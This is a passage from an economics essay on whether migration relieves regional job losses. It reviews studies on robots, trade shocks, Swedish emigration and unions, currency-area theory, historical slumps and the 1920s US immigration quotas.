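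Faber and colleagues trace the difference to jobs outside the factories. Where firms installed robots, employment also fell in shops and in business and professional services. Chinese imports did not have this effect, and in places with a large service sector they raised employment outside manufacturing. One possible reason is that robots and imports save firms different amounts of money, and these savings can help other local businesses grow. In the researchers' model, a plausible difference in savings is enough to account for the whole contrast.

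The service jobs that robots destroyed, or prevented firms from creating, were often for highly skilled people, who respond to job prospects more than twice as strongly as less skilled people. Robots reduced population growth only in zones whose neighbours had many highly skilled residents. Most of the people who changed their plans therefore appear to have been professionals who would otherwise have moved in, and few appear to have been displaced factory workers. Employment and wages in these zones still remained lower for years.

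The population results depend on the method. An earlier study by Greenland and colleagues found that Chinese imports did change local populations, and Faber and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their own stricter controls for other trends. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that robots reduced population in only some of their estimates. The finding that newcomers stay away is better supported, since Autor and colleagues found the same for imports with much more detailed data.

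### Why did displaced workers stay?

Bräuer and colleagues conclude that migration responded four times as strongly in Prussia as in the recent United States. They infer this from employment, which was about 18 per cent lower after 15 years in the hardest-hit quarter of Prussian counties and 8 per cent lower after 25 years in the hardest-hit quarter of American ones. The exact ratio means little, because employment is an imperfect guide to migration and the shocks may have differed in size. But the American workers whom Autor and colleagues followed moved less after the shock, which is hard to reconcile with a strong safety valve.

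Housing costs and income support can make a move unprofitable even when the destination has more jobs. A hypothetical laid-off worker has a 60 per cent chance of a job at $2,400 a month at home and an 80 per cent chance of one at $2,800 in a booming city. Expected pay is $1,440 a month at home and $2,240 in the city, a difference of $800. If rent is $600 at home and $1,400 in the city, that advantage disappears. If the worker can also claim $1,000 a month when out of work, staying becomes better by $200 a month on average, because the worker is more likely to need the benefit at home.

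High city rents and close families might keep people from moving at any time, but they do not by themselves explain why moves fell, or why workers in exposed zones moved less than workers elsewhere. Local rents tend to fall when factories close, so wages or benefits go further, which could encourage people to stay. Laid-off workers may also have used up the savings they needed for a move, or the places they would have gone to may have been losing jobs as well. Autor and colleagues list all of these explanations but do not test them against one another.

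Their results suggest that income support only partly explains why people stayed. By 2019, people who had worked in manufacturing in exposed zones were almost as likely to have a job as similar workers elsewhere. Benefits may have kept some of them in place during the first ten years, when the employment gap was larger, but benefits can hardly explain why so many stayed after finding other local work. Housing costs are a plausible obstacle to moving, and Bräuer and Kersting recommend affordable homes in growing cities, but none of these studies measures how many moves high rents prevented.

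The lack of suitable city jobs probably matters more, at least in explaining the contrast with Prussia. A Prussian farmhand could start in a machine works with little training and no experience. Today a worker's skills are often specific to an occupation or industry, and Chinese competition hit the same industries all over the country. A furniture maker who moved to another furniture town would have found factories closing there too. But other research cited by Autor and colleagues finds that less-educated Americans did move in response to the rise and fall of coal mining and to mass layoffs.

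Family ties help explain who moves. The foreign-born population responded more to Chinese competition than the native-born population did, as expected if people with fewer local ties leave more easily. Some immigrants who lost work may have returned to their home countries. Manufacturing areas also have an unusually large share of residents born in the same state. Cornish miners had families and chapels to leave behind too, but many had relatives in Michigan or South Australia, so family connections could make leaving easier as well as harder.

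Age may matter most of all. In Cornwall, males aged 15 to 34 made up more than two thirds of net male departures in most decades. In American zones exposed to Chinese imports, the population aged 18 to 24 fell by 1 to 2 per cent, relative to other zones, in the first five or six years after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but it had recovered by 2010. Older workers have fewer years to recover the cost of a move, and often have a house to sell in a falling market. Most of the long-run fall in factory employment in exposed zones came from young men not taking factory jobs. They could choose another trade or town before starting work, while the older workers whose jobs disappeared mostly stayed.

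## Does emigration calm politics at home?

In England in 1830, threshing machines provoked fewer riots near factory towns, where labourers had somewhere else to go. Bräuer and Kersting likewise credit migration with the lack of political polarisation in Prussian counties that faced competition from American grain. Both findings fit the safety-valve theory's political claim that the chance to leave keeps discontented people quiet. Studies of emigration to other countries have reached conflicting conclusions about this claim, and the most detailed found that emigration made Swedish workers more militant.

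### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the terms usually used to discuss this question in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike how a firm or a state treats them can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things by complaining, organising or voting, which he called voice. If the most discontented people emigrate, political pressure may ease because too few are left to press for reform.

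The opposite prediction is that the option to leave strengthens the people who stay. Employers have to offer more to workers who might sail for New York, and those workers risk less by joining a union. Karadja and Prawitz (2018), in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, trace this argument back to the eighteenth-century French statesman Turgot, who expected America's welcome for the oppressed to force European governments "to be just and enlightened". Turner made a similar argument about wages and the frontier. Hirschman himself wrote in 1978 that exit might encourage voice, after considering how many European states had become democracies following the age of mass migration.

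### Frost, ports and Swedish unions

About 1.3 million Swedes emigrated between 1860 and 1920, equal to a quarter of the country's average population in that period. To measure how emigration affected politics, Karadja and Prawitz looked for a cause of emigration unrelated to local politics. Comparing places with many and few emigrants would not show the effect, because a harsh employer might both drive people abroad and keep unions out.

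Karadja and Prawitz used frost to estimate how emigration affected local politics in Sweden. Frosts in the growing seasons of 1864 to 1867 ruined harvests and set off the first wave of emigration, and in 1869 alone nearly 1 per cent of Sweden's population left. But hunger could change local politics even if nobody emigrated, and so could living near Gothenburg or Malmö, the ports that handled more than 95 per cent of emigrants. Karadja and Prawitz therefore controlled for both frost and distance to a port, and used only the combination of the two as an instrument for emigration. In effect, they tested whether frost led to more emigration, and later to different politics, in places near a port than in places farther away.

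A month counted as a frost shock if it had far more freezing days than normal for that place and time of year. The median municipality had three such months in the four growing seasons. A one-standard-deviation increase in the instrument raised emigration over the next half century by 14 per cent. The effect lasted because emigrants sent tickets home, and up to half of later travellers used them. Frosts outside the growing season, which did not harm crops, had no clear effect on emigration.

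From 1900 onwards, places with more emigration had more members in the labour movement (the unions and the Social Democratic Party). Karadja and Prawitz calculate that doubling emigration raised membership by 2.3 per cent of the population, enough to move an average municipality to the 90th percentile. Because they measure emigration in logarithms, their coefficient implies about 1.6 per cent, which is still a large effect.

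These members also took part in strikes. In 1909 employers tried to cut wages and locked out thousands of workers, and the unions replied with a general strike of 300,000 people. An extra 10 per cent of emigration raised participation in the strike by 0.32 percentage points. In the national elections from 1911 to 1921, it raised turnout, which averaged 60 per cent, by about 0.8 points, and the left's share of the vote, which averaged 24 per cent, by 1.2 points. Karadja and Prawitz still found an effect on left-wing voting in elections between 1998 and 2014.

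Local governments in high-emigration areas also spent more on welfare. They already did so in 1918, when a rich resident's vote in municipal elections could count for up to 40 times as much as a poorer one's, which suggests that local elites made concessions before they had to. Karadja and Prawitz calculate that in 1919, after voting became equal, doubling emigration raised spending by 1.1 kronor a head, or 40 per cent of the average. Correcting for the logarithms again would reduce this to a little under 30 per cent. Small municipalities with more emigration were also more likely to replace open town meetings, which the local elite could easily dominate, with elected councils.

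### A strike threat and a steamship ticket

The sawmill town of Ljusne shows how emigration could help organisers. The main employer owned every building there and banned political and union activity. In 1906 the local Social Democrats sent an angry telegram to the king. Their leaders lost their jobs, and the police threatened others with eviction. More than a hundred workers then left for America, where many people from Ljusne had gone before. National press coverage of the departures badly damaged the owner's reputation. When the plant closed a year later, the company promised pensions to its older workers.

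Unions elsewhere used emigration deliberately. In Stockholm they taught English and helped members leave, and after the 1909 strike failed, a socialist newspaper urged workers to emigrate. But Ljusne also supports Hirschman's first argument, because the town lost many of its boldest workers. The Swedish evidence implies that, over several decades, other workers more than replaced them.

National politicians also responded to emigration. Landowners complained of a labour shortage, and others worried about losing conscripts. A public commission set up to find ways of ending emigration published a 21-volume report in 1913. It recommended improving life for ordinary Swedes instead of stopping them at the ports.

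A lasting shortage of workers does not easily explain the stronger unions. By 1890, places with more emigration did not have noticeably smaller populations, because fewer of their people had moved elsewhere in Sweden and families had more children. Workers there still gained influence, which makes the bargaining explanation more plausible. However, Karadja and Prawitz also found that industry grew faster in these areas, which would have made organising easier.

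### The dispute over the Swedish result

The economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom objected that about 30 per cent of Swedish emigrants were missing from the data in Karadja and Prawitz's 2019 study in the *Journal of Political Economy*. These gaps would bias the result if the records were worse in some places than in others. *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, Pettersson-Lidbom's 2022 comment on the article, adds that the frosts may also have changed migration within Sweden, which could itself affect local politics, and that the instrument predicts emigration too weakly to be useful. After correcting for any one of these problems, Pettersson-Lidbom found no relationship between emigration and politics.

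The concern about weakness is serious. The study covers about 2,400 municipalities, but their frost records come from only 32 weather stations, so neighbouring places often share the same reading and provide far fewer than 2,400 independent tests. Karadja and Prawitz (2020) had already answered an earlier version of the comment in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom*. They reported two tests in which missing emigrants did not bias the results, and argued that Pettersson-Lidbom's extra controls removed most of the variation that the method needs.

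The size of the Swedish effect is therefore uncertain and may be zero. Karadja and Prawitz find that emigration strengthened the labour movement and Pettersson-Lidbom finds that it made no difference, but neither finds that it calmed Swedish workers.

### Land reform in Mexico

Evidence from Mexico supports the opposite view. After the revolution that began in 1910, the government started breaking up large estates, and communities could petition for a share of the land. Many Mexicans were leaving to work in the United States at the time. The crash of 1929 halted this emigration for reasons unrelated to village politics in Mexico.

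Sellars (2016) compared land redistribution in areas of high and low emigration before and after the 1929 crash. Its fixed-effects method compares each area with its own past, so lasting differences such as soil or distance from the border cannot explain the result. Land reform lagged in high-emigration areas before 1929. The pattern reversed after 1930, which is consistent with people demanding land at home once they could no longer go north.

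The crash made it harder to leave, but it also sent migrants home, so villages that had lost many people may have had more landless men to sign a petition. Evidence from other periods makes it less likely that the Depression alone explains the result. In a book abstract from the University of Oxford, Sellars reports that collective action and land redistribution in Mexico from 1917 to 2000 and El Salvador from the 1960s to the 1980s increased when migration became harder and decreased when it became easier.

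Protests can decline even when people have neither left nor lost interest. *Demobilization Through Inaction* (Sellars 2025) uses more than 4,000 Mexican land petitions to study how officials could defuse protest by leaving requests undecided. Villagers who still hoped for a legal grant had less reason to try anything more radical. A government could therefore keep the countryside quiet, at least for a time, even if people could not emigrate.

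### Italian councils after 2008

During the recession that began in 2008, Italian mayors and councillors were becoming younger and better educated on average, according to Bocconi University. Many young Italians were also leaving for northern Europe, where they needed no work permit as citizens of the European Union.

In *Does emigration delay political change?* (2017), Massimo Anelli and Giovanni Peri examined whether these departures slowed the change. Their instrument combined economic conditions in foreign countries with each municipality's earlier links to those countries. If Germany was hiring, for example, a town that had long sent people there should lose more residents than one whose emigrants had gone to Spain, regardless of local politics in either town.

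In municipalities with more emigration, the shares of young people, graduates and women among elected officials grew more slowly. Political participation was lower, and parties opposed to the status quo won a smaller share of the vote. These municipalities were also more likely to have their council dismissed, which suggests that they were governed worse.

A town that loses its young graduates has fewer of them to elect, even if everyone who stays wants change as much as before. Emigration may also change how those who stay behave. In a study of Italian businesses, Anelli, Basso and colleagues found that emigration removed highly entrepreneurial people and also lowered the rate at which other locals started firms. Political activity among those who stay could fall in a similar way if the person who would have organised a campaign has moved to London.

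### Who leaves and what they send back

Emigration can change an election result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a town has 100 voters, split evenly between left and right. If ten leave and eight of them are on the left, the right's share rises from 50 to 53 per cent. Giesing, Schikora and Shima (2023) conclude that emigration raised the right-wing share in Poland in this way, because left-leaning votes were lost. Polish citizens can vote from abroad, but turnout among emigrants rarely exceeds 10 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent in Poland.

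Swedish emigrants were younger than the people they left behind but otherwise fairly similar. To test whether their results could be explained by who left, Karadja and Prawitz assumed that every emigrant, had they stayed in Sweden, would have kept out of the labour movement and voted against the left. The effect on the left's vote fell by about half, but it remained, as did the effect on membership. The departure of conservatives could therefore explain only part of the shift in Sweden, though who left may explain much more in Italy and Poland.

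Money that emigrants send home could weaken protest by making life there more bearable. IZA World of Labor's *The effect of emigration on home-country political institutions* lists remittances among the reasons people who stay may put less pressure on their government. Remittances were less than 1 per cent of Sweden's national income, so any such effect was probably small there.

Emigrants can also bring home political ideas, and many who crossed the Atlantic later returned. But American ideas do not seem to have driven the growth of Swedish unions. If they had, emigration should also have raised membership of temperance lodges and free churches, which had strong American connections, and it did not. Today's migrants may have more influence, since Karadja and Prawitz cite several studies in which emigration to more democratic countries encouraged democracy at home.

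### Leaving as a threat and as an alternative

The contrast between Sweden and Mexico may depend on how dangerous it is to organise and how attractive it is to leave. In an invented example, a worker earns 100 kronor a month. If he helps to start a union, he has an even chance of raising his pay to 130. If the union fails, his employer blacklists him and he earns 40. He would average 85 by organising, less than he earns now, so he keeps quiet.

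Now suppose a cousin in Chicago can find him a job worth 90 to him, after allowing for the cost of the move and the pain of leaving home. He would not take it while he has his present job, but he could fall back on it if the union failed. Organising is now worth 110, so he joins. If the job in Chicago were worth 140, more than he could win at home, he would leave instead.

The result changes if the worker has little to lose from a failed campaign. If he could still earn 90 at home afterwards, he would organise even without a cousin abroad, and a job worth 140 in Chicago would only draw him away. Emigration should therefore encourage protest most where employers punish it harshly and where most people would find life abroad tolerable but would rather stay home.

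Sweden fits the first version fairly well. Employers there fired, evicted and blacklisted union members, and family networks made the threat to leave believable. Mexico is closer to the second, because villagers had a legal way to petition for land and could earn much more across the border. The fit is loose, since Mexican petitioners could also face repression. The two groups also bargained with different people. A Swedish mill owner lost money when his workers left, while a Mexican official deciding on a petition might be relieved to see the petitioners go.

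### If nobody can leave

How politics changes when people can no longer emigrate has largely to be inferred, although Mexico after 1929 comes close to a test. If organising is fairly safe, people who would have emigrated should turn to protest, petitions and votes, as Mexican villagers apparently did. But if a failed attempt to organise would ruin workers, losing the refuge abroad should make them more cautious, and a quiet town could then be a sign of fear.

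Organisations may outlast the conditions that helped create them. The estimated effect of past emigration on Swedish labour membership kept growing during the First World War, when few people could leave. Karadja and Prawitz suggest that established unions found it easier to attract members and relied less on the threat of emigration.

That threat, like a strike, works only if employers need the workers. Karadja and Prawitz doubt that rulers who live on oil or minerals would respond as Sweden's elites did. By the same reasoning, if demand for labour fell at home just as opportunities to emigrate disappeared, threatening to leave or strike would give workers less power. They would then depend much more on the vote, where they have one.

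## What happens when origin and destination are hit together?

A Swedish mill worker with a cousin in Chicago could find work there only while employers were hiring. If demand for labour falls in Sweden and Chicago at about the same time, emigration does little for those who stay and may not help those who leave. Economists developed much of the theory behind this while studying currencies, and the slumps of the past 150 years partly test it. In the worst slumps, emigration fell or reversed when workers most needed to leave. But no slump has hit every place equally, and people kept moving to places that were hit less hard.

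### Labour mobility as a cure for local shocks

In *A Theory of Optimum Currency Areas* (1961), the economist Robert Mundell considered how large an area should share one currency. He imagined a continent where the East makes cars and the West produces lumber. Carmakers become more productive, which leaves the continent with too many cars and too little lumber, so the East has unemployment and the West has rising prices. If the East had its own currency, a fall in its value would make cars cheaper abroad and put people back to work. If the whole continent shares one currency and wages do not fall, the East needs its unemployed to move to the lumber towns. Mundell concluded that a currency should cover a single region, meaning an area within which workers and capital move easily.

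Moving works in this example because demand shifts from the East to the West. Each worker who moves reduces unemployment in the East and the labour shortage in the West. If demand falls in both, there is no shortage to fill, and newcomers compete with local people who also need work. *Is Europe an Optimum Currency Area?* defines a good currency area as one where disturbances affect all regions alike and labour moves freely between them. A shock common to every region is easier for a central bank to handle, because one interest rate can suit them all, but harder for workers to escape by moving.

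A local shock can also become a common one. Mundell notes that under the gold standard, which fixed exchange rates between countries, a depression in one country spread to others through trade, because its people bought fewer foreign goods. Many economists blamed this for the worldwide depression after 1929. The destination's economy may therefore weaken soon after the first emigrants arrive.

### A worked example

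Suppose the origin and the destination have 100 workers each, and the wage in each region falls with the square root of employment:

wage = A / √L

L is the number of workers and A is the strength of demand. If a tenth of the workers leave, the wage rises by about 5 per cent, much as in the Atlantic models with fixed capital. Wages are higher at the destination, but the cost of moving and attachment to home keep the remaining workers where they are. They move only if the ratio between the two wages changes, and they stop when it returns to its original level.

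If demand falls by 20 per cent in the origin alone, employers there would pay the same 100 workers 20 per cent less. People leave until 0.8/√L in the origin equals 1/√L in the destination, at which point the origin has 78 workers and the destination has 122. The table adds three cases in which demand also falls in the destination.

| Fall in demand in the origin | Fall in demand in the destination | Workers who move | Final change in pay in both regions |
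|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 22 leave the origin | −9.4% |
| 20% | 10% | 12 leave the origin | −14.9% |
| 20% | 20% | None | −20% |
| 20% | 30% | 13 return to the origin | −24.8% |

Migration spreads the loss over both regions. In the first row, this more than halves the loss for workers in the origin, but workers in the destination lose more. In the third row, both regions have already lost the same share, so there is no difference for migration to even out. In the last row, earlier emigrants come home, and the origin takes on part of the destination's loss as well as its own.

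A common shock stops this extra migration, but it does not erase an existing wage gap. If the origin paid 50 shillings a week and the destination 100, a 20 per cent fall in both leaves 40 and 80. Someone who moves still doubles his pay, and earns more than he did at home before the shock. Young people who would have emigrated anyway still have a reason to go. But the gap has shrunk from 50 shillings to 40, so if the fare has not changed, a move that was only just worth the cost no longer is.

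The example leaves out unemployment and assumes that everyone who wants to move can do so at once, and both simplifications matter a great deal in practice.

### How American states recover

The unemployment rate in Massachusetts rose from 3.2 per cent in 1987, well below the national rate, to 9 per cent in 1991, well above it. Blanchard and Katz (1992), in *Regional Evolutions*, studied how American states had recovered from earlier shocks of this kind. The migration they studied was also within one country.

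Blanchard and Katz estimated that for every 100 jobs a state lost relative to the national trend, 30 more people were unemployed in the first year and 5 stopped looking for work. They inferred that the other 65 had left the state, or had not moved there as they otherwise would have. After five to seven years unemployment was back to normal, even though most of the lost jobs had not come back, and migration accounted for the whole adjustment. Wages fell too, but house prices fell with them, so people seem to have moved mainly because they could not find work.

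The first-year figure was probably too high. When Blanchard and Katz used a survey that counts employed people instead of jobs, the figure dropped from 65 to 40. They also assumed that unexpected changes in a state's employment came from changes in employers' demand for workers. If retirees and people who want sunshine move to Arizona and some take jobs there, that assumption makes it look as though the jobs attracted them.

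Dao, Furceri and Loungani (2017), in *Regional Labor Market Adjustment in the United States*, checked the result against direct records of migration. They used each state's mix of industries, combined with those industries' growth in the rest of the country, as an instrument for local demand. They found no statistically significant net out-migration in the first year, when nearly all the lost jobs showed up as unemployment. They also found that the migration response over the first five years had weakened since the early 1990s, because fewer people were leaving struggling states.

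Foschi, House and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, agree that migration responds slowly but disagree that the response has weakened. They used four separate causes of changes in demand, including military spending and Chinese imports. At first, changes in unemployment accounted for about 80 per cent of a change in employment, but after five years migration accounted for roughly 60 per cent. Using data going back to the 1950s, they found the amount of migration for each job gained or lost stayed about the same.

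Americans move between states less often than they did in the 1970s. Brookings' *Do American workers still move to find work?*, which introduces a podcast with two of the researchers, attributes this more to changes in regional economies than to changes in workers. The effects of shocks on employment and population have varied by decade, so the disagreement may come partly from the choice of years. Foschi and colleagues also found that arrivals changed more than departures, as they did in the places that lost factories to Chinese competition. A state can therefore recover without many of its displaced workers leaving.

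All three studies compare each state with the others, so they leave out changes that affect the whole country at once. These national swings explain about two thirds of the yearly change in employment in the average state, and more than four fifths in several manufacturing states. When national employment fell by 1 per cent, Michigan's typically fell by 1.7 per cent. Moving to another state can help only with the difference between the two states.

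That difference tends to widen in a recession, because industries such as construction and car-making suffer more than others. Dao and colleagues found that migration responds more strongly to gaps between states in recessions than in normal times. Most of the extra movement was into states that were doing better. Departures from the worst-hit states rose less, and only towards the end of the recession. Migration therefore still provides some relief in a national slump, but the worst-hit states benefit least.

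### Atlantic slumps before 1914

Emigration before the First World War mainly followed business conditions in the destination, so Europe would have benefited if American booms had coincided with European slumps. Jerome's *Migration and Business Cycles* (1926) compared indices of trade, prices and production from 1870 to 1913 and found that American and European business mostly rose and fell together. The United States, Britain and Germany all boomed in the early 1870s and early 1880s, were depressed in the middle of the 1890s, and peaked in 1907 before dropping sharply in 1908. Exceptions included 1892, when American business improved while British and German business worsened.

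Jerome saw that emigration helps the unemployed less if slumps coincide. Heavy emigration in good years takes workers away when there is plenty to do at home. In bad years it sends them into a depressed labour market abroad, and he wrote that migration in a joint slump would be "a refuge of despair".

Few Europeans took that refuge in 1908. In *Cyclical Fluctuations of Selected Elements in Migration*, a chapter of the same book, Jerome (1926) reports that immigration to the United States fell by 39 per cent in the year to June 1908. It fell by 54 per cent among unskilled labourers but only 12 per cent among professionals. Many earlier immigrants also went home. Counting both permanent and temporary moves, about 610,000 foreign men and boys arrived that year and about 609,000 left. Almost all of the net inflow of 210,000 were women and girls, who were less likely to be looking for paid work.

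The chance of finding a job can explain such a collapse, but wages alone cannot, because American wages were still far above those in Italy or Poland. Suppose a man has a 90 per cent chance of work at 50 shillings at home and a 95 per cent chance at 100 shillings abroad. Moving raises his expected pay from 45 to 95 shillings. In a slump that hits both places, his chance drops to 80 per cent at home and, because employers tend to hire newcomers last, to 60 per cent abroad. Moving now raises his expected pay only from 40 to 60 shillings, even though neither wage has changed. An unemployed labourer in Pittsburgh also had to pay for food and lodging, while in his home village he might have family to live with.

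Hardship at home had little influence on when Italians left. Their arrivals in the United States rose and fell more closely with American business (a correlation of 0.55) than with Italian foreign trade (0.34). The second correlation is also positive, so Italians were if anything more likely to leave when Italian trade was doing well. Bad harvests made little difference either. In most of the years when more Italians left after a poor harvest, American iron production had also been rising. The Italian figures are weaker than the others because Jerome had only imports and exports to measure Italian business conditions.

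When the United States had bad years, a smaller share of Italian emigrants went there and emigration to the rest of the world held up better, which gave some relief. But emigration to several countries could still fall together when they were all in the same slump.

These interruptions were short. In the year to June 1910, foreign men and boys arriving in the United States outnumbered those leaving by about 560,000. Slumps mostly changed when people left, and over decades the wage gap mattered more than the business cycle. Hatton and Ward report that the ratio of American to Irish wages fell by 17 per cent between the late 1870s and the eve of the First World War, which cut emigration by 4 people a year for every thousand in Ireland.

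### The Great Depression

The slump that began in 1929 lasted too long for most people to wait it out. According to official American figures, more people left the United States for good than settled there in every year from 1932 to 1935. In the year to June 1932, about 103,000 left and 36,000 arrived. Tighter visa rules explain part of the fall in arrivals, but not why so many residents left. Hundreds of thousands of Mexicans also went home in the 1930s, many under pressure from American officials. As in the last row of the table, workers returned to their origin countries just when those countries had too few jobs for the people already there.

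The Empire Settlement Act of 1922 gave Britain the kind of outlet that Wilmot-Horton had wanted a century earlier. It let the government share the cost of passages, training and farms with the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the British Empire such as Canada and Australia. More than 400,000 people emigrated with this help by the mid-1930s, nearly all of them before the Depression took hold. Then wheat and wool prices collapsed, and the Dominions, which had their own unemployed to support, stopped helping migrants pay for the journey. Hatton and Ward note that Australia severely restricted immigration, even from Britain, in 1930, followed by New Zealand in 1931 and Canada in 1932.

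Through most of the 1930s, more people returned to Britain from overseas than left, although nearly three million Britons were out of work at the worst point. In the 1820s, the usual objections to assisted emigration had been its cost and Malthus's argument that population growth would fill the vacuum emigrants left. In the 1930s, public money was available, but assisted emigration failed because the destination countries no longer wanted labour.

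The slump was less even within Britain. In 1932 more than a third of insured workers in Wales had no job, compared with about one in seven in London. New factories making cars and electrical goods were opening in the Midlands and the South East, and several hundred thousand people left Wales between the wars. From 1928 the government helped some unemployed miners and their families move, although many later went back. A displaced Welsh miner in the 1930s had better prospects in Oxford or Slough than in Ontario.

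### The Dust Bowl

The Great Plains suffered a local disaster on top of the Depression. Drought and wind stripped soil from the fields, and wheat fell from $1.18 a bushel in 1928 to 38 cents in 1932. Many of the farmers and labourers who left went to California, again without crossing a national border. In *Refugees From Dust and Shrinking Land*, Long and Siu (2016) traced 4,210 male heads of households from the 1930 census to the 1940 census. The men came from the twenty worst-eroded counties, around the Oklahoma and Texas panhandles.

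By 1940, 52 per cent of the men in these twenty counties had left their county, compared with 29 per cent of men elsewhere in the country. But 47 per cent had also left during the 1920s, when farming there was expanding. Long and Siu therefore conclude that the population fell by 19 per cent mainly because far fewer people moved in. Farmers were less likely to leave than people in other occupations. Nearly two thirds of those who left stayed in Colorado, Kansas, Oklahoma or Texas.

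The 1940 census also asked people where they had lived in 1935, and the answers from 843 Plains counties give a somewhat different picture. About 7 per cent of residents aged 25 to 55 had moved more than 200 miles. The figure was 2.6 percentage points higher for badly eroded counties than for lightly eroded ones in the same state with a similar history. Arrivals fell, but by less than departures rose, and the fall may have been chance. These answers are probably a better guide to departures than matching names between censuses, which can confuse two men and record a move that never took place. However, they cover a much wider area and only the second half of the decade.

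Erosion lowered land values in the worst-hit counties by 30 per cent relative to lightly eroded ones. Yet the same census shows that in 1939, wages were only 1.3 per cent lower for people who had lived in those counties in 1935, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Groups that moved more also lost less, which suggests that migration helped. But the wage figures cover only people who worked at least half the year, so they miss those who suffered most, and they leave out farmers' profits.

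Migration seems to have spread a local loss even during a national depression, but it could not relieve the depression, which had also reached California. Migrants from the Plains earned much less than Californians did, and many Californians resented them. In early 1936 the Los Angeles police sent officers to the state's borders to keep poor migrants out.

### The end of guest-worker recruitment

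By 1973 about 2.6 million foreigners were working in West Germany, most of them from Turkey, Yugoslavia, Italy and other countries around the Mediterranean. The German government had signed recruitment agreements with these countries when its factories were short of labour. In November 1973, weeks after Arab oil producers cut supplies, the government stopped recruiting workers from outside the European Community. France and other neighbours took similar steps around then. German unemployment rose from under 300,000 in 1973 to more than a million in 1975.

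The oil shock also hurt Turkey and Yugoslavia, which had been sending workers to West Germany, because they too had to pay more for fuel. Their unemployed could no longer go to West Germany for work just as their own economies were suffering, and some emigrants came home and joined the unemployed. The number of foreign workers in West Germany fell to about 1.9 million by 1976.

The total foreign population shrank much less. Turkish workers who went home could no longer count on getting back in, so many stayed and brought their families over. Italians were freer to leave because, as Community citizens, they could come back when jobs returned. In the worked example, people move back as soon as the destination becomes less attractive. In practice, they also consider whether they will be able to return later, so a closed border can discourage departures as well as arrivals.

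### Southern Europe after 2008

The 2008 financial crisis hit many countries at once, but they recovered at very different rates. By 2013 more than a quarter of the workforce in Spain and Greece was unemployed, compared with about 5 per cent in Germany. Germany and Britain were hiring, and southern Europeans could work in either without a permit. Hundreds of thousands of people left Greece and Portugal in the years after the crash. Some Portuguese went to Angola, a former colony with an oil boom, reversing an earlier flow of migrants. In Spain, many of those who left were immigrants from Latin America or eastern Europe who returned home or moved on to another country.

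These moves fit Mundell's theory better than the 1930s do, because demand had fallen much further in some places than in others. House, Proebsting and Tesar (2018), in *The Benefits of Labor Mobility in a Currency Union*, found that cyclical unemployment varied much more between euro-area countries than between American states. Migration responded to these gaps, but less than in the United States. Language and family ties are likely reasons for the weaker response, since the law allowed people to move.

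Even a large outflow cannot eliminate unemployment on this scale. Suppose a country has 100 workers and 25 of them are unemployed. If five of the unemployed find work abroad, they may be much better off, but the unemployment rate at home falls only from 25 to 21 per cent. It falls less if some of the emigrants leave jobs that nobody then fills, or if local shops lose the emigrants' business.

### How slumps differ from technological change

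Slumps are an imperfect guide to what happens when a technology destroys jobs in many countries at once. A slump ends, so it often makes sense to wait before moving. Suppose moving costs 100 and would raise a worker's income by 30 a year for the next ten years. If a slump wipes out that gain for the first two years, the worker loses nothing by staying home until it ends. This helps explain why emigration fell so steeply in 1908 and recovered so quickly.

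Now suppose that a new technology permanently lowers the wage by 20 per cent in both countries. The gain from moving falls from 30 to 24 a year, but over ten years it still adds up to 240, well above the cost. Waiting two years would lose the worker 48, so one who can get in and find a job should go at once. Migration collapsed in past slumps, but a lasting common shock would probably discourage it less, as long as a wage gap remained and borders stayed open. This doesn't mean that the workers who stay would benefit, because if both countries lose equally there is still no extra migration to relieve them.

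Slumps also cut demand across most occupations, while machines usually replace particular kinds of work and can raise demand for others, as when more productive car factories left Mundell's continent short of lumber. A machine that reaches every country at once may therefore be a common shock for one occupation but not for workers in general. Unless the growing occupation was abroad, a displaced worker would then gain more from changing occupation than from changing country. This was true of threshers who could reach a mill town and of Prussian farmhands who took the train to Berlin.

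The worst case for displaced workers would be a fall in demand for labour as widespread as in a slump and as lasting as one caused by machines. The potato blight came close to this within Ireland, but most survivors could look to America, which was still short of labour. No past episode shows what people would do if the destination countries had permanently stopped needing more workers.

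## What happened when destinations closed their borders?

In the slumps before 1914, emigration fell mainly because jobs abroad disappeared. For most of the 1920s, American employers were hiring, but the United States let in only a fraction of the Europeans who wanted to come. The American quota laws therefore show how restricting immigration affects both the sending and receiving countries when jobs are still available.

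### How the quotas worked

The Emergency Quota Act of 1921 capped yearly immigration from each European country at 3 per cent of the number of people born there who were living in the United States in 1910. The caps totalled about 360,000 a year, compared with around 800,000 arrivals a year in the early 1910s. The Immigration Act of 1924 cut the rate to 2 per cent and counted residents in 1890 instead of 1910. From 1929, a formula based on the ancestry of the white population set the total at about 150,000 a year.

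The change of census year hurt southern and eastern Europeans most, because few of them had arrived by 1890. The number of people born in Italy living in the United States was about 180,000 in 1890 and about 1.34 million in 1910. While Congress was debating the second law, Time reported that Italy's allowance was about 42,000 a year. The new formula cut it to fewer than 4,000.

*The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets* (Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues, 2021) reports that nearly six million southern and eastern Europeans entered the United States between 1902 and 1910, and fewer than a million did in the decade after the quotas. Their share of all immigrants fell from 70 per cent in the 1910s to 15 per cent after 1924. Germany, Ireland and other northern and western European countries got generous quotas and often did not fill them. The quotas did not apply to Canada,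 Mexico or the rest of the Americas, and immigration from there in the 1920s was four times what it had been in the 1900s.

### Italians who could no longer leave

Italian arrivals fell by 85 per cent after the first law. Coluccia and Spadavecchia (2020), in *The Economic Effects of Immigration Restriction Policies*, studied how this affected the places the emigrants would have left. Poverty could have caused both emigration and later changes in those places, so they compared districts that had similar emigration rates but sent people to different countries. If people from one district had mostly gone to New York and people from another to Buenos Aires or Marseille, the quotas closed the usual route only for the first.

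To find out where emigrants came from, they collected 2.7 million records of Italians who landed at Ellis Island and matched 1.6 million of them to a home town. They then measured each district's exposure to the quotas as

exposure = (emigrants to the United States ÷ all emigrants) × (all emigrants ÷ population)

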